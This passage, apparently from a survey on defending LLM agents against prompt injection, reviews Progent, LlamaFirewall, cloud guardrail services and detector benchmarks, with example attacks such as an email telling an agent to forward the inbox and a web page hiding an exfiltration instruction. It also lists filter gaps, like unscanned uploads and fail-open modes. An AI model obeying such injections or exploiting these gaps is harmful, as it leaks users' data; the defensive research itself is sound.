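Progent, from Shi and colleagues, checks an agent's tool calls against a list of rules without changing the agent's design. A rule allows or forbids a tool, and can set conditions on its arguments, such as requiring a particular recipient. Progent enforces the rules in code and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a language model uses the user's request to write a first policy, which allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list contains an instruction to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes new rules for reading mail, looking up the account and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account, the model narrows the rule for posting to Slack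 to that account.

One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the code blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

An injection could also persuade the policy model to propose a rule that allows the attack. Progent therefore applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

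A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

where A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current policy P allows. A solver for logical formulas checks this condition without a language model. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval, from a person or from settings chosen in advance. The guarantee is that the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. But Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in that test, so the guarantee did not contribute to the result. A policy that never changed after the user's request reduced the ASR to 2.5%, so most of the protection evidently came from working out which tools the task needed before reading any untrusted text. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates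 needed approval.

Narisetty and colleagues, whose company LaunchSafe builds tools of this type, tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer, and got a less favourable result. Progent reduced the ASR from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. A model this small may write poor policies.

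Progent can handle the to-do list that defeats CaMeL's planner, as long as someone approves the extra tools. If the approval settings block all extra tools, the agent can't finish. Progent doesn't track where an argument came from, so if the rules let the agent email Bob, an injection could change what the email says. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the protection is only as good as the rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

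The defences also work together. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, adding Progent to Meta-SecAlign cut the attack success rate from 4.8% to 0.3%.

### Removing a capability

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a design rule that involves no model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel, the OWASP contributor, related it to what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent should have no more than two of these in a session unless a person approves its actions.

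The email assistant has all three properties. Its developer could remove the tool that sends mail and let the assistant write drafts for the user to send. If the assistant has no other way to send data out, an injection can't make it leak the user's messages. But the user loses automatic replies, and an injection can still distort a summary or a draft. Fogel called the rule a helpful heuristic but not a complete defence, since researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

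A developer can also keep a tool and restrict its use in the application's own code. The code might, for example, reject any email to an address outside the company. No such email can then go out through that tool, whatever the model outputs, but an injection could still make the model send something harmful to a colleague. The rule also blocks legitimate mail to customers. Lists of approved commands can even help an attacker. Fogel described attacks that were easier because the list already contained the commands the agent needed.

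Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from security specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. They recommend blocking all tool calls by default, checking each one with a policy engine such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, and having a person approve high-impact actions. They also advise letting an agent retrieve only records that its user could open in the normal application, so it can't leak anything the user couldn't see. Their guidance includes filters that remove personal information from outputs, but these have to recognise the information first, so they only make a leak less likely.

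### What is in production

Commercial models have used the instruction hierarchy since 2024, when OpenAI built it into GPT-4o mini, according to the StruQ paper. In their work on Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues tested later commercial models by putting injections in tool outputs, which developers train these models to give lower priority. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. On SEP, a benchmark of simpler instruction-following tasks, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%. The companies may have concentrated on agents, where an injection can do more damage. The models may also have other, undisclosed protections, so the results can't show how much the hierarchy contributes.

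Meta-SecAlign's public weights may be used commercially, but Chen and colleagues call the model an initial step. Spotlighting and sandwiching need only a few lines of code, so any developer can add them. Companies were already using policy engines to control access to software and cloud services before they had agents. The guidance from Amazon and SANS is for companies that are running or building agents.

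CaMeL and Progent still appear to be research prototypes. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on benchmarks, and Narisetty and colleagues note that adopting it means rewriting the agent. Nikolaou and colleagues are still adding basic functions to it, such as a check of the whole plan before the first tool runs. Progent is easier to install because it can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two widely used agent toolkits, but tested those agents on simulated tasks, not with real users.

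## How guardrail products are assembled from published research

Most of the guardrails that companies run consist of detectors and ordinary software that selects the texts to check and acts on the results. Papers on detectors often don't describe that software. LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in 2025, is a useful example because its code and a paper about its design are both public.

### LlamaFirewall part by part

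*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that runs three kinds of scanner at different points in an agent's work. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* describes a fourth kind, which developers write themselves.

| Scanner | What it reads | Method | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | User messages and tool outputs | Small text classifier | 19 or 92 ms per 512 tokens, depending on the version |
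| AlignmentCheck | The user's request and the agent's reasoning and actions | Large language model as judge | 0.9 and 1.5 seconds for two steps of one example |
| CodeShield | Code the agent writes | Pattern rules and code analysis | Under 70 ms for about 90% of inputs, 300 ms or more for the rest |
| Custom scanners | Inputs, plans or outputs | Text patterns or a prompt to a language model | None given |

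In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a travel agent to plan a cheap beach holiday. The agent reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to an outside server. Prompt Guard scans the page first, and if it flags the text, LlamaFirewall drops the page before the model reads it. If Prompt Guard misses the injection, the agent may start summarising the chat history. AlignmentCheck compares each action with the user's request, and since summarising the chat history has nothing to do with planning a holiday, LlamaFirewall should halt the agent before it sends anything.

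AlignmentCheck's judge receives the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier steps and its latest action. Chennabasappa and colleagues leave out the tool outputs so that text from a hostile web page can't reach the judge directly. The agent's reasoning may still repeat that text, so they suggest scanning the reasoning with Prompt Guard first.

Leaving out the tool outputs also removes evidence the judge might need. In another example, the user asks an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent opens the first site and then an address the user never mentioned, and the judge correctly flags the second visit. But the judge would have seen much the same record if the first site had moved to a new address.

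CodeShield flags insecure code, which a coding agent can write without any attacker being involved. For example, the agent may copy an unsafe way of building database queries from a popular post. On a hand-labelled set of code written by language models, CodeShield flagged 79% of the insecure code, and 96% of the code it flagged was insecure.

Much of this builds on earlier research. AlignmentCheck, for example, resembles Task Shield, a 2024 research system that also compares an agent's actions with the user's request. The new work was largely combining the parts, and their order matters because they add delay. If an agent reads 20 passages of 512 tokens and takes 20 actions, the larger Prompt Guard would add about two seconds, and AlignmentCheck would add about 20 seconds if each check took one second. Chennabasappa and colleagues call AlignmentCheck experimental and recommend it mainly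 for agents that handle sensitive data or critical actions.

### What the replays measured

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the combination on published AgentDojo transcripts from ten models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model had attempted the 97 tasks once without an attack and once under a single type of attack.

| Guardrail | ASR | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
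| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck prevented most of the attacks but also stopped about one in ten of the tasks the agents would otherwise have completed. Adding Prompt Guard helped, but the combined attack success rate was still higher than the roughly 1.2% expected if the two scanners missed attacks independently, so they probably share some weaknesses.

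The researchers ran LlamaFirewall on finished transcripts, not alongside a live agent. They counted an attack as prevented if either scanner raised an alarm at any point, even if the agent had already done the damage, which could make the ASR look too low. The measure of completed tasks may instead make LlamaFirewall look worse than it is, because any false alarm counted as a failed task, even though a live agent might still have planned the holiday without one harmless web page.

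Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDojo covers a narrow class of attacks. They also built 600 scenarios with simulated smartphone apps, half of which contained attacks, covering seven techniques in all. With Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught over 83% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Much smaller Llama models raised more false alarms.

The software company Red Hat sees this as a general weakness of guardrails. Its *Beyond guardrails* (2026) argues that a filter has to be fast, so it usually runs on a weaker model than the one it protects and can miss an instruction that the stronger model understands. A filter as capable as the main model would avoid this but make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares guardrails to web application firewalls, which catch known attacks on websites but don't repair the software behind them.

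### Frameworks and closed services

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which dates from 2023, is a more general framework. Developers write rules that intercept or change a model's inputs and outputs, and a rule can call another model to make a decision. How well the framework protects an application depends on the rules and detectors the developer adds. LlamaFirewall comes with detectors already chosen, though developers can replace them.

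Microsoft, Google and Amazon offer guardrails as closed services. A customer sends text to Prompt Shields, Model Armor or Bedrock Guardrails and receives a verdict, but can't inspect or retrain the model that produced it. The companies document the categories and settings in some detail but explain little about the models.

The categories show some influence from published taxonomies. Microsoft divides user attacks by technique into attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations, role-play and encoding. Its list for attacks in documents combines the same techniques with goals such as fraud and gathering information. However, the response Microsoft documents contains only two yes-or-no values, for whether Prompt Shields detected an attack and whether it blocked the text. A developer therefore can't use the categories to treat suspected fraud differently from role-play.

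In June 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced an improved filter that distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injections "on the backend", according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines both as attacks in user prompts, so it covers direct prompt injection but doesn't discuss instructions hidden in a document or tool output.

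### Two routes out of the laboratory

Microsoft turned its own spotlighting research into a product feature. Hines and colleagues published the method in 2024, and Microsoft announced it as part of Prompt Shields at its Build conference in 2025. Microsoft refers developers to the paper for the original experiments. In mid-2026 the feature was still in preview and off by default.

The service uses base64 encoding, which Hines and colleagues recommended only for the most capable models. Microsoft's documentation omits that advice but describes practical problems that matter more in a product. Encoded documents use more tokens, which raises the cost, and a large document may no longer fit in the model's input. The model also sometimes tells the user, without being asked, that a document was in base64.

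PIGuard, which Li and Liu first described in 2024, spread through an open release. By early 2026, Washington University in St. Louis had reported that PIGuard came first in a test of open guardrails by Mozilla.ai, a company that develops open AI software. The university has an interest in that result because one of its laboratories helped develop the detector.

Mozilla.ai also maintains any-guardrail, an open collection that gives developers a common way to call different detectors. Along with open models, it includes an entry called *Azure Prompt Shields*, which connects to Microsoft's service and cites the spotlighting research. A collection like this makes it easier to replace one detector with another, but developers still have to decide how to use the results.

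### Settings that papers leave open

A benchmark usually gives a detector one text at a time and counts its mistakes. It doesn't specify which texts an application should send to the detector, or what the application should do if the detector returns no result. The table summarises what Meta's paper and the three companies' main pages on these filters disclose.

| Choice | LlamaFirewall | Prompt Shields | Model Armor | Bedrock Guardrails |
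|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts scanned | User input, tool outputs, agent's actions, code | User input, documents, tool outputs | Prompts and responses | User prompts |
| Threshold | Developer can set it | Yes-or-no result | Three confidence levels | Low, medium or high strength |
| After a detection | Drop the text or halt the agent | Annotate or block | Log only, or log and block | Report only, or block |
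| If the filter fails | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the Google product | Not covered |
| Retraining schedule | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Developers also have to decide which text the filter scans, and they can easily leave gaps. A banking assistant's system prompt and an attacker's message may both begin by telling the model what role to play, so a filter that scans both could mistake the system prompt for an attack. AWS therefore asks developers to put tags around the user's part of the prompt, so that the filter checks only that part. In two of AWS's interfaces for calling a model, if a developer forgets the tags, the filter doesn't check for prompt attacks.

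Which text Model Armor scans depends on the product it is used with, and it misses every attack in text it doesn't scan, however well its detector does on a benchmark. Its integration with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's service for building applications on its models, doesn't scan PDFs and other uploaded files, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, so developers have to send those to Model Armor separately. The integration with Gemini Enterprise, a workplace assistant, does scan uploaded files, but Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* says it doesn't screen conversations with custom agents that the customer's organisation has built.

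Model Armor also examines each prompt and response separately, without the earlier conversation, and doesn't decode encoded text. A developer who combined it with base64 spotlighting would have to scan documents before encoding them.

Google's Model Armor offers three threshold levels. At "High", it flags only near-certain violations, while at "Low and above" it flags even slight indications. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting at the middle level for prompt injection and jailbreaks, or at "High" for applications like Gemini Enterprise. It advises caution with "Low and above", which can cause many false alarms. Even so, sample configurations in Google's instructions for the Agent Platform use "Low and above", and one of them also turns on blocking.

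These levels don't correspond to published error rates. A customer who chooses "High" on Model Armor can't tell from the setting whether one harmless email in a hundred or one in ten thousand will cause an alarm, and AWS's strength levels have the same problem. Cloudflare, which sells network security, instead returns a score from 1 to 99, with low scores indicating a likely injection, and lets the customer choose the cut-off. This allows finer adjustment, but customers still need their own labelled texts to measure the error rates at any cut-off. Microsoft tells customers to do their own testing.

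All three cloud services can report an attack without blocking it. The application can then add a warning, ask the user or send the text to a reviewer, but its developer has to build that step. Blocking is simpler but sometimes removes more than necessary. For example, Gemini Enterprise discards an entire uploaded document even when the only violation it finds is in one image.

Google advises customers to begin by logging detections without blocking anything, to see how much a filter would block before it affects anyone. On the Agent Platform, the command that turns on Model Armor for a whole project selects this mode by default. If a company never changes the setting, the filter blocks no attacks, and if the company hasn't enabled Google's logging service either, it has no useful record of them.

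When a filter doesn't return a result, an application can continue without the check (failing open) or refuse the request (failing closed). Google does both with the same detector, Model Armor. The Agent Platform fails open if Model Armor is unreachable, returns an error or isn't available in the region. Gemini Enterprise fails closed by default, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*. This blocks all interactions with the assistant until the check works again, though an administrator can change the setting.

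If a filter fails open on a share f of requests, and the failures have nothing to do with which texts are attacks, the share of attacks it catches is

TPR_live = (1 − f) × TPR.

If an application fails open, letting requests through when its detector is unavailable, a detector with a TPR of 90% that is unavailable for 1% of requests would catch 89.1% of attacks. That's a small loss on average, but any attack during an outage goes unfiltered. Failing closed prevents this but stops the application for legitimate users too. An email assistant that can only write summaries might reasonably fail open, while one that can send money probably shouldn't.

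New attacks appear after a detector's training ends, so its detection rate may fall even if the software stays the same. Vendors can retrain the detector, but the new version may score the same texts differently, which would make the customer's earlier tests out of date. Google identifies versions of its filters, and project-wide settings use the one called "Stable" unless the customer chooses another.

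AWS released its 2025 improvements to Bedrock Guardrails as a separate "Standard" tier and kept the older "Classic" one. Customers who want the new filter have to let AWS process requests in other regions. Classic supports only English, French and Spanish, according to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, and doesn't detect attempts to extract the system prompt. Two companies that both report using Bedrock Guardrails could therefore have quite different protection.

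### Unit 42's comparison of cloud guardrails

Buyers who want to compare closed services need someone to run them on the same texts. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published such a test, *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, in 2025. It compares three large cloud platforms without naming them. The tests ended before 10 March 2025.

The 1,000 benign prompts included general questions, maths problems, requests to review code and descriptions of images. The 123 malicious prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks, and had all succeeded against a model before. Unit 42 used the same language model on every platform and turned on all the safety filters at their strictest settings. It tested the input and output filters separately.

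| Platform | Benign prompts blocked at input (of 1,000) | Jailbreaks blocked at input (of 123) | Harmful answers blocked at output (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 112 | 13 |
| 3 | 131 | 114 | 8 |

Platform 2 did best overall, blocking almost as many jailbreaks as Platform 3 with far fewer false positives. Of the 131 benign prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions, so its false-positive rate depends heavily on how many such questions the test contained. Unit 42 reports that Platform 1's input filter blocked 65 jailbreaks and missed 51, which leaves seven of the 123 unexplained.

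For the last column, the input filters were off and the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, leaving 14 harmful answers for the output filters to catch. Unit 42 concludes that output filters often fail when the model doesn't refuse. That fits Platforms 1 and 3, but Platform 2's filter stopped 13 of the 14. With so few cases, a difference of one or two answers between platforms means little.

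The test also gives a rough value for q, the share of missed attacks that succeed. Without any filter, the model complied with 14 of the 123 jailbreaks, or 11%. Of the 51 that Unit 42 counted as misses for Platform 1's input filter, five led to harmful answers, or about 10%. None of the 20 misses on the other two platforms led to a harmful answer, but only about two would be expected at an 11% rate.

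These results are for the platforms' combined filters at their strictest settings, though Google, for one, suggests that customers start with less strict ones. Filters for violence or hate may have blocked some of the jailbreaks because of their subject, so the numbers don't measure the jailbreak detectors alone. Because the malicious prompts were all single user messages, the results provide no evidence about instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs.

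Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells products for protecting AI systems. It advertises them in the report but didn't include them in the test. The report doesn't name the platforms, so buyers can't use the results to choose between them, and outsiders can't repeat the test on the same services. The products have also changed. AWS added its new tier and Microsoft its spotlighting feature after Unit 42 finished testing.

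## False alarms, thresholds and rare attacks

In most applications, nearly all the texts a detector scans are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector scans N texts, of which a share π are attacks. It correctly flags TPR × πN attacks and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − π)N benign texts. Its precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and N cancels out:

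precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

Suppose a company scans a million texts with a filter that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and one in a thousand of those texts is an attack.

| | Texts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Benign | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,890 | 989,110 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are real attacks, a precision of 8.3%. A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need about 180 hours to find them all.

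Catching more attacks would hardly help. Even a detector that caught all 1,000 would have a precision of 9.1%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% while keeping the TPR at 90% would raise precision to 47%. The ratio of real alarms to false ones shows why:

real alarms / false alarms = (TPR / FPR) × (π / (1 − π))

With one attack per 999 benign texts, the TPR has to be 999 times the FPR for half the alarms to be real. The TPR can't exceed 100%, so reaching that ratio depends mostly on lowering the FPR.

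A slower second check on the flagged texts can also help, because attacks are much more common among them than in the original traffic. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 810 attacks and about 100 harmless texts, for a precision of 89%. But the company would miss 190 attacks instead of 100. Two detectors trained on similar data would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

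### Testing at very low false-positive rates

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that a deployable detector needs an extremely low false positive rate because benign traffic is far more common than attacks. They are particularly concerned about model providers that scan everything their customers send. Much of that traffic is ordinary chatbot conversation, which they treat as free of injections because users are unlikely to attack themselves. This assumption leaves out users who try to override a company's instructions through direct injection, but it fits most people who ask a chatbot everyday questions.

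Their benchmark combines chatbot requests with prompts from applications, and puts injections only in the application prompts. They trained detectors on 20,000 examples and tested them on about 24,000 from other data sets. The phrases linking the original task to the injected one also differed between training and testing, so a detector couldn't succeed just by memorising them. They looked for the thresholds at which each detector had false positive rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%.

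| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa (184M) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

AUC is a poor guide to how many attacks a detector catches at a low false-positive rate (FPR). Prompt Guard 1 has a higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a 1% FPR. At its default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 1 caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of benign texts. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring false alarms down to about 1%. They used only the model's jailbreak score, after Meta's developers told them that this label was closest to their definition of injection.

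The difference between the two PromptShield models is also large, although the DeBERTa version uses the same kind of encoder as InjecGuard and Protect AI's detectors. Bigger models generally did better, but a 223-million-parameter model from Google's FLAN-T5 family caught 70.7% of attacks at a 1% FPR, while a version more than three times its size caught 55.6%.

Applied to the company with a million texts and 1,000 attacks, the rates for the 8-billion-parameter detector would give these results:

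| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 948 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.5% | 878 | 4,995 | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 653 | 999 | 39.5% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 500 | 48.7% |

At the strictest threshold, nearly half the alarms are real, but the detector misses more than half the attacks. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. A company that only adds a warning to flagged emails can tolerate many more false alarms than one that deletes them.

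These figures probably overstate how well the PromptShield detectors perform. The training and test attacks used many of the same basic strategies, even though their wording differed. Jacob and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the test data itself, and say they should have used separate validation data. The lowest rates also depend on very few texts. Even if all 24,000 test examples had been benign, an FPR of 0.05% would have meant just 12 false alarms. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps the FPR below 0.1% on its own traffic, a company would need about 3,000 benign texts without a single false alarm.

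A threshold also has to suit the type of text. Jacob and colleagues trained one version of their detector without chatbot conversations and set its threshold for an FPR of 0.05% on application prompts. On chatbot conversations, the same threshold gave an FPR of 0.32%, more than six times as high. Including conversations in training reduced this to 0.06%, but the share of attacks caught in application prompts fell from 70.9% to 53.7%. They say it's slightly better to leave the conversations out if the detector will only scan application data.

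### Harmless questions about security

PIDS-Bench, published by Shire and Kim in September 2026, tests how much false alarms increase on difficult benign texts. They trained three of the seven detectors it covers: a simple classifier based on weighted counts of words and word pairs, and fine-tuned versions of DistilBERT and DeBERTa. The other four are two ready-made injection detectors, Protect AI v2 and DeBERTa-PI, and two models that Shire and Kim class as broader safety filters, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 1B.

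The ordinary test contains 3,918 prompts, 53% of them attacks. There are also five stress sets:

| Stress set | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-benign | 1,472 | Harmless prompts that resemble attacks |
| Obfuscated | 405 | Attacks with disguised characters |
| Domain shift | 2,000 | Medical, legal, financial and coding texts, half of them attacks |
| Structural shift | 1,998 | Benign prompts and attacks in unusual formats |
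| Balanced subtype | 2,297 | Six types of attack, with benign prompts |

In the hard-benign set, 872 prompts come from three public collections of conversations and instructions, filtered for subjects such as security and system prompts. The other 600 were written for the benchmark. In an audit of 200 prompts, the two annotators agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases.

In the table below, the three trained detectors use a threshold of 0.5 and the rest use their default settings. Results for the two trained neural detectors are averages over five training runs. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is the true-positive rate.

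| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Public security-related prompts flagged | Purpose-written prompts flagged | Benign prompts in unusual formats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% | 100.0% |
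| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% | 22.2% |

DeBERTa had the best F1 on the ordinary test but flagged almost a third of the public prompts related to security. In one example from the benchmark, someone asks for help writing a system prompt that resists attempts to hijack the assistant's role. The word-count classifier gave this request an 85% probability of being an attack.

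Shire and Kim suggest that training on injections causes over-defence, since their own detectors raised more of these false alarms than the two broader filters did. But those filters also caught fewer than half of the attacks in the ordinary test, so they may just flag less of everything. Protect AI's detector doesn't fit the explanation either, because it is trained on injections yet flagged the smallest share of the public prompts.

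They then tried every threshold for their own three detectors, but none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the public prompts. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average FPRs were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for word counts and 27.7% for DistilBERT. Changing the threshold didn't help because many false alarms had very high scores. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of the hard-benign prompts a score of at least 0.9, in the same range as real attacks.

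The result depends partly on how many missed attacks a company will accept. At the threshold that lowered its false positive rate on the whole hard-benign set to 5%, DistilBERT caught only 78.9% of attacks. Shire and Kim had to use the set's correct labels to choose that threshold.

More training data helped only with prompts like those added. When Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security-related examples, DeBERTa's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the purpose-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. The same could be true of PIGuard, whose extra training sentences closely resembled the NotInject test. Shire and Kim haven't tested whether adding examples more like the public prompts would work better.

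Phrasing and format also affect false alarms. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of public prompts with instruction-like phrasing, such as a request to play a character, and 24.7% of the rest. It also flagged 71.9% of benign prompts wrapped in JSON, a format that tools often return. However, those prompts came from the hard-benign set, so many would have caused a false alarm without the JSON.

The FPRs on these stress sets are not estimates of the FPR on ordinary traffic, as Shire and Kim emphasize. On the benign prompts in the ordinary test, DeBERTa's FPR was only 1.2%. If 2% of an application's benign texts resembled the public security-related prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary ones, its overall FPR would be about 1.8%. If half resembled the security-related prompts, as might happen at a help desk for security engineers, the FPR would be about 16%.

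Even the lower rate on ordinary prompts leads to poor precision when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculated it for the two fine-tuned detectors, with thresholds chosen to maximise F1 on validation data:

| Benign texts per attack | Precision, DeBERTa | Precision, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (90:10) | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

DeBERTa's TPR is about 75 times its FPR, and all three of its precision figures follow from that ratio. It reaches an F1 of 0.988 only because more than half of the test prompts are attacks. With 999 benign texts per attack, its F1 would be about 0.13.

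### False alarms add up in long documents

One window above the threshold is usually enough to flag a whole document. If each benign window has a chance f of a false alarm, and the errors in the m windows are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

A filter with a 1% false-alarm rate per window has an 18% chance of raising a false alarm on a document of 20 windows. With 512-token windows, that document is about 10,000 tokens long, roughly the length of an academic paper. To keep the rate for the whole document at 1%, the rate per window would have to be about 0.05%, the strictest level in the PromptShield test.

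The errors aren't really independent, because windows from the same document share a subject and format. If one window of a security manual looks like an attack, others probably will too. False alarms would then fall in fewer documents, and the rate per document could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. False alarms also accumulate when an agent reads many tool outputs during one task, so the share of tasks blocked can be much higher than the share of outputs flagged.

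### LongPIBench

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) tested detectors on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The benchmark covers paper reviews, job applications, code reviews and email summaries. Each task has 100 documents generated by GPT-5 and a set of real ones, such as rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron. The attacked versions contain a planted request for a favourable result, presented as coming from someone in authority, such as the conference organisers.

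The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the eight data sets.

| Detector | Clean documents flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's DeBERTa classifier | 0% | 0% |
| Embedding classifier | 0% | 0% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% | 97–100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 86–100% |
| Attention Tracker | 17–53% | 50–100% |
| PIShield | 0% | 15–87% |
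| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 0–67% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–100% | 95–100% |

Four of the nine detectors gave almost the same answer for every document, so they provided no useful information. The reasons probably differ. Protect AI's sample code cuts texts off at 512 tokens, and the main tests appear to have placed the attack near the end of the document, so a classifier run that way would have received the text without the attack. In known-answer detection, a small model may fail to repeat the secret string after thousands of tokens, which would also explain DataSentinel's false alarms. All four researchers behind LongPIBench had worked on DataSentinel, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

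Liu left the DistilBERT classifier out of the fifteen-detector comparison because it flagged every benign passage from software documentation. Those passages were at most 220 words long, so the classifier's problem isn't only with long text.

PIShield, which reads a language model's internal activations, was the only detector to catch some attacks in every set without flagging any clean documents. Its own paper, *PIShield* (2025), also reported few false alarms on long texts, and extremely high false-alarm rates for DataSentinel and Attention Tracker. The two papers share several authors, so this isn't independent confirmation. With 100 documents in a set, zero false alarms is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 4%.

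Longer input weakened at least one defence that doesn't use a detector. When Liu and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign only a paper's abstract, none of the attacks succeeded. With the full paper, 78% succeeded, and in their main results the figure was 100%. They caution that the larger version may do better.

### Why Prompt Guard 2 did so much worse

Prompt Guard 2 flagged at least 41% of the clean documents in every LongPIBench set. But on clean tool outputs from two agent benchmarks, Liu measured false-positive rates of 0.0% to 0.6% for the filter's two versions.

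The most likely reason is how the researchers ran Prompt Guard 2. Liu split long texts into 512-token segments, as Meta instructs, but Liu and colleagues tested segments only in a separate experiment. They added that experiment because detectors may struggle to process a long input at once. In their main test, Prompt Guard 2 probably received whole documents many times longer than the inputs Meta designed it for. Cutting the documents off at 512 tokens wouldn't produce these results, because the detector would have missed attacks near the end, and it caught nearly all of them.

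Accumulated false alarms can't fully explain the difference. At a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per window, a clean document with 20 independent windows would be flagged 11% of the time, but Prompt Guard 2 flagged 75% of the clean papers that GPT-5 had written. The type of text may matter too, since a research paper or a long email thread contains far more varied language than a short record from a simulated tool.

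Splitting the documents didn't solve the problem in LongPIBench. With smaller segments, most detectors caught more attacks but flagged more clean documents, and no segment size gave any of them a good balance between detection and false alarms. A developer who plans to scan long documents therefore can't assume that Prompt Guard 2's low FPR on short tool outputs will hold, even after splitting the text as Meta recommends. The relevant rate is the share of complete, clean documents that the detector flags when it uses the same segments and threshold as the application.

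## What benchmark scores predict about a detector in use

Developers and their customers usually compare detectors by their scores on public benchmarks. But researchers designed most of these benchmarks to test whether a language model or an agent obeys an attack. To test a detector with them, someone has to turn the test cases into labelled texts and add harmless ones. The score depends on how they do this, and on whether the detector's developers trained it on similar material.

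### Injection benchmarks

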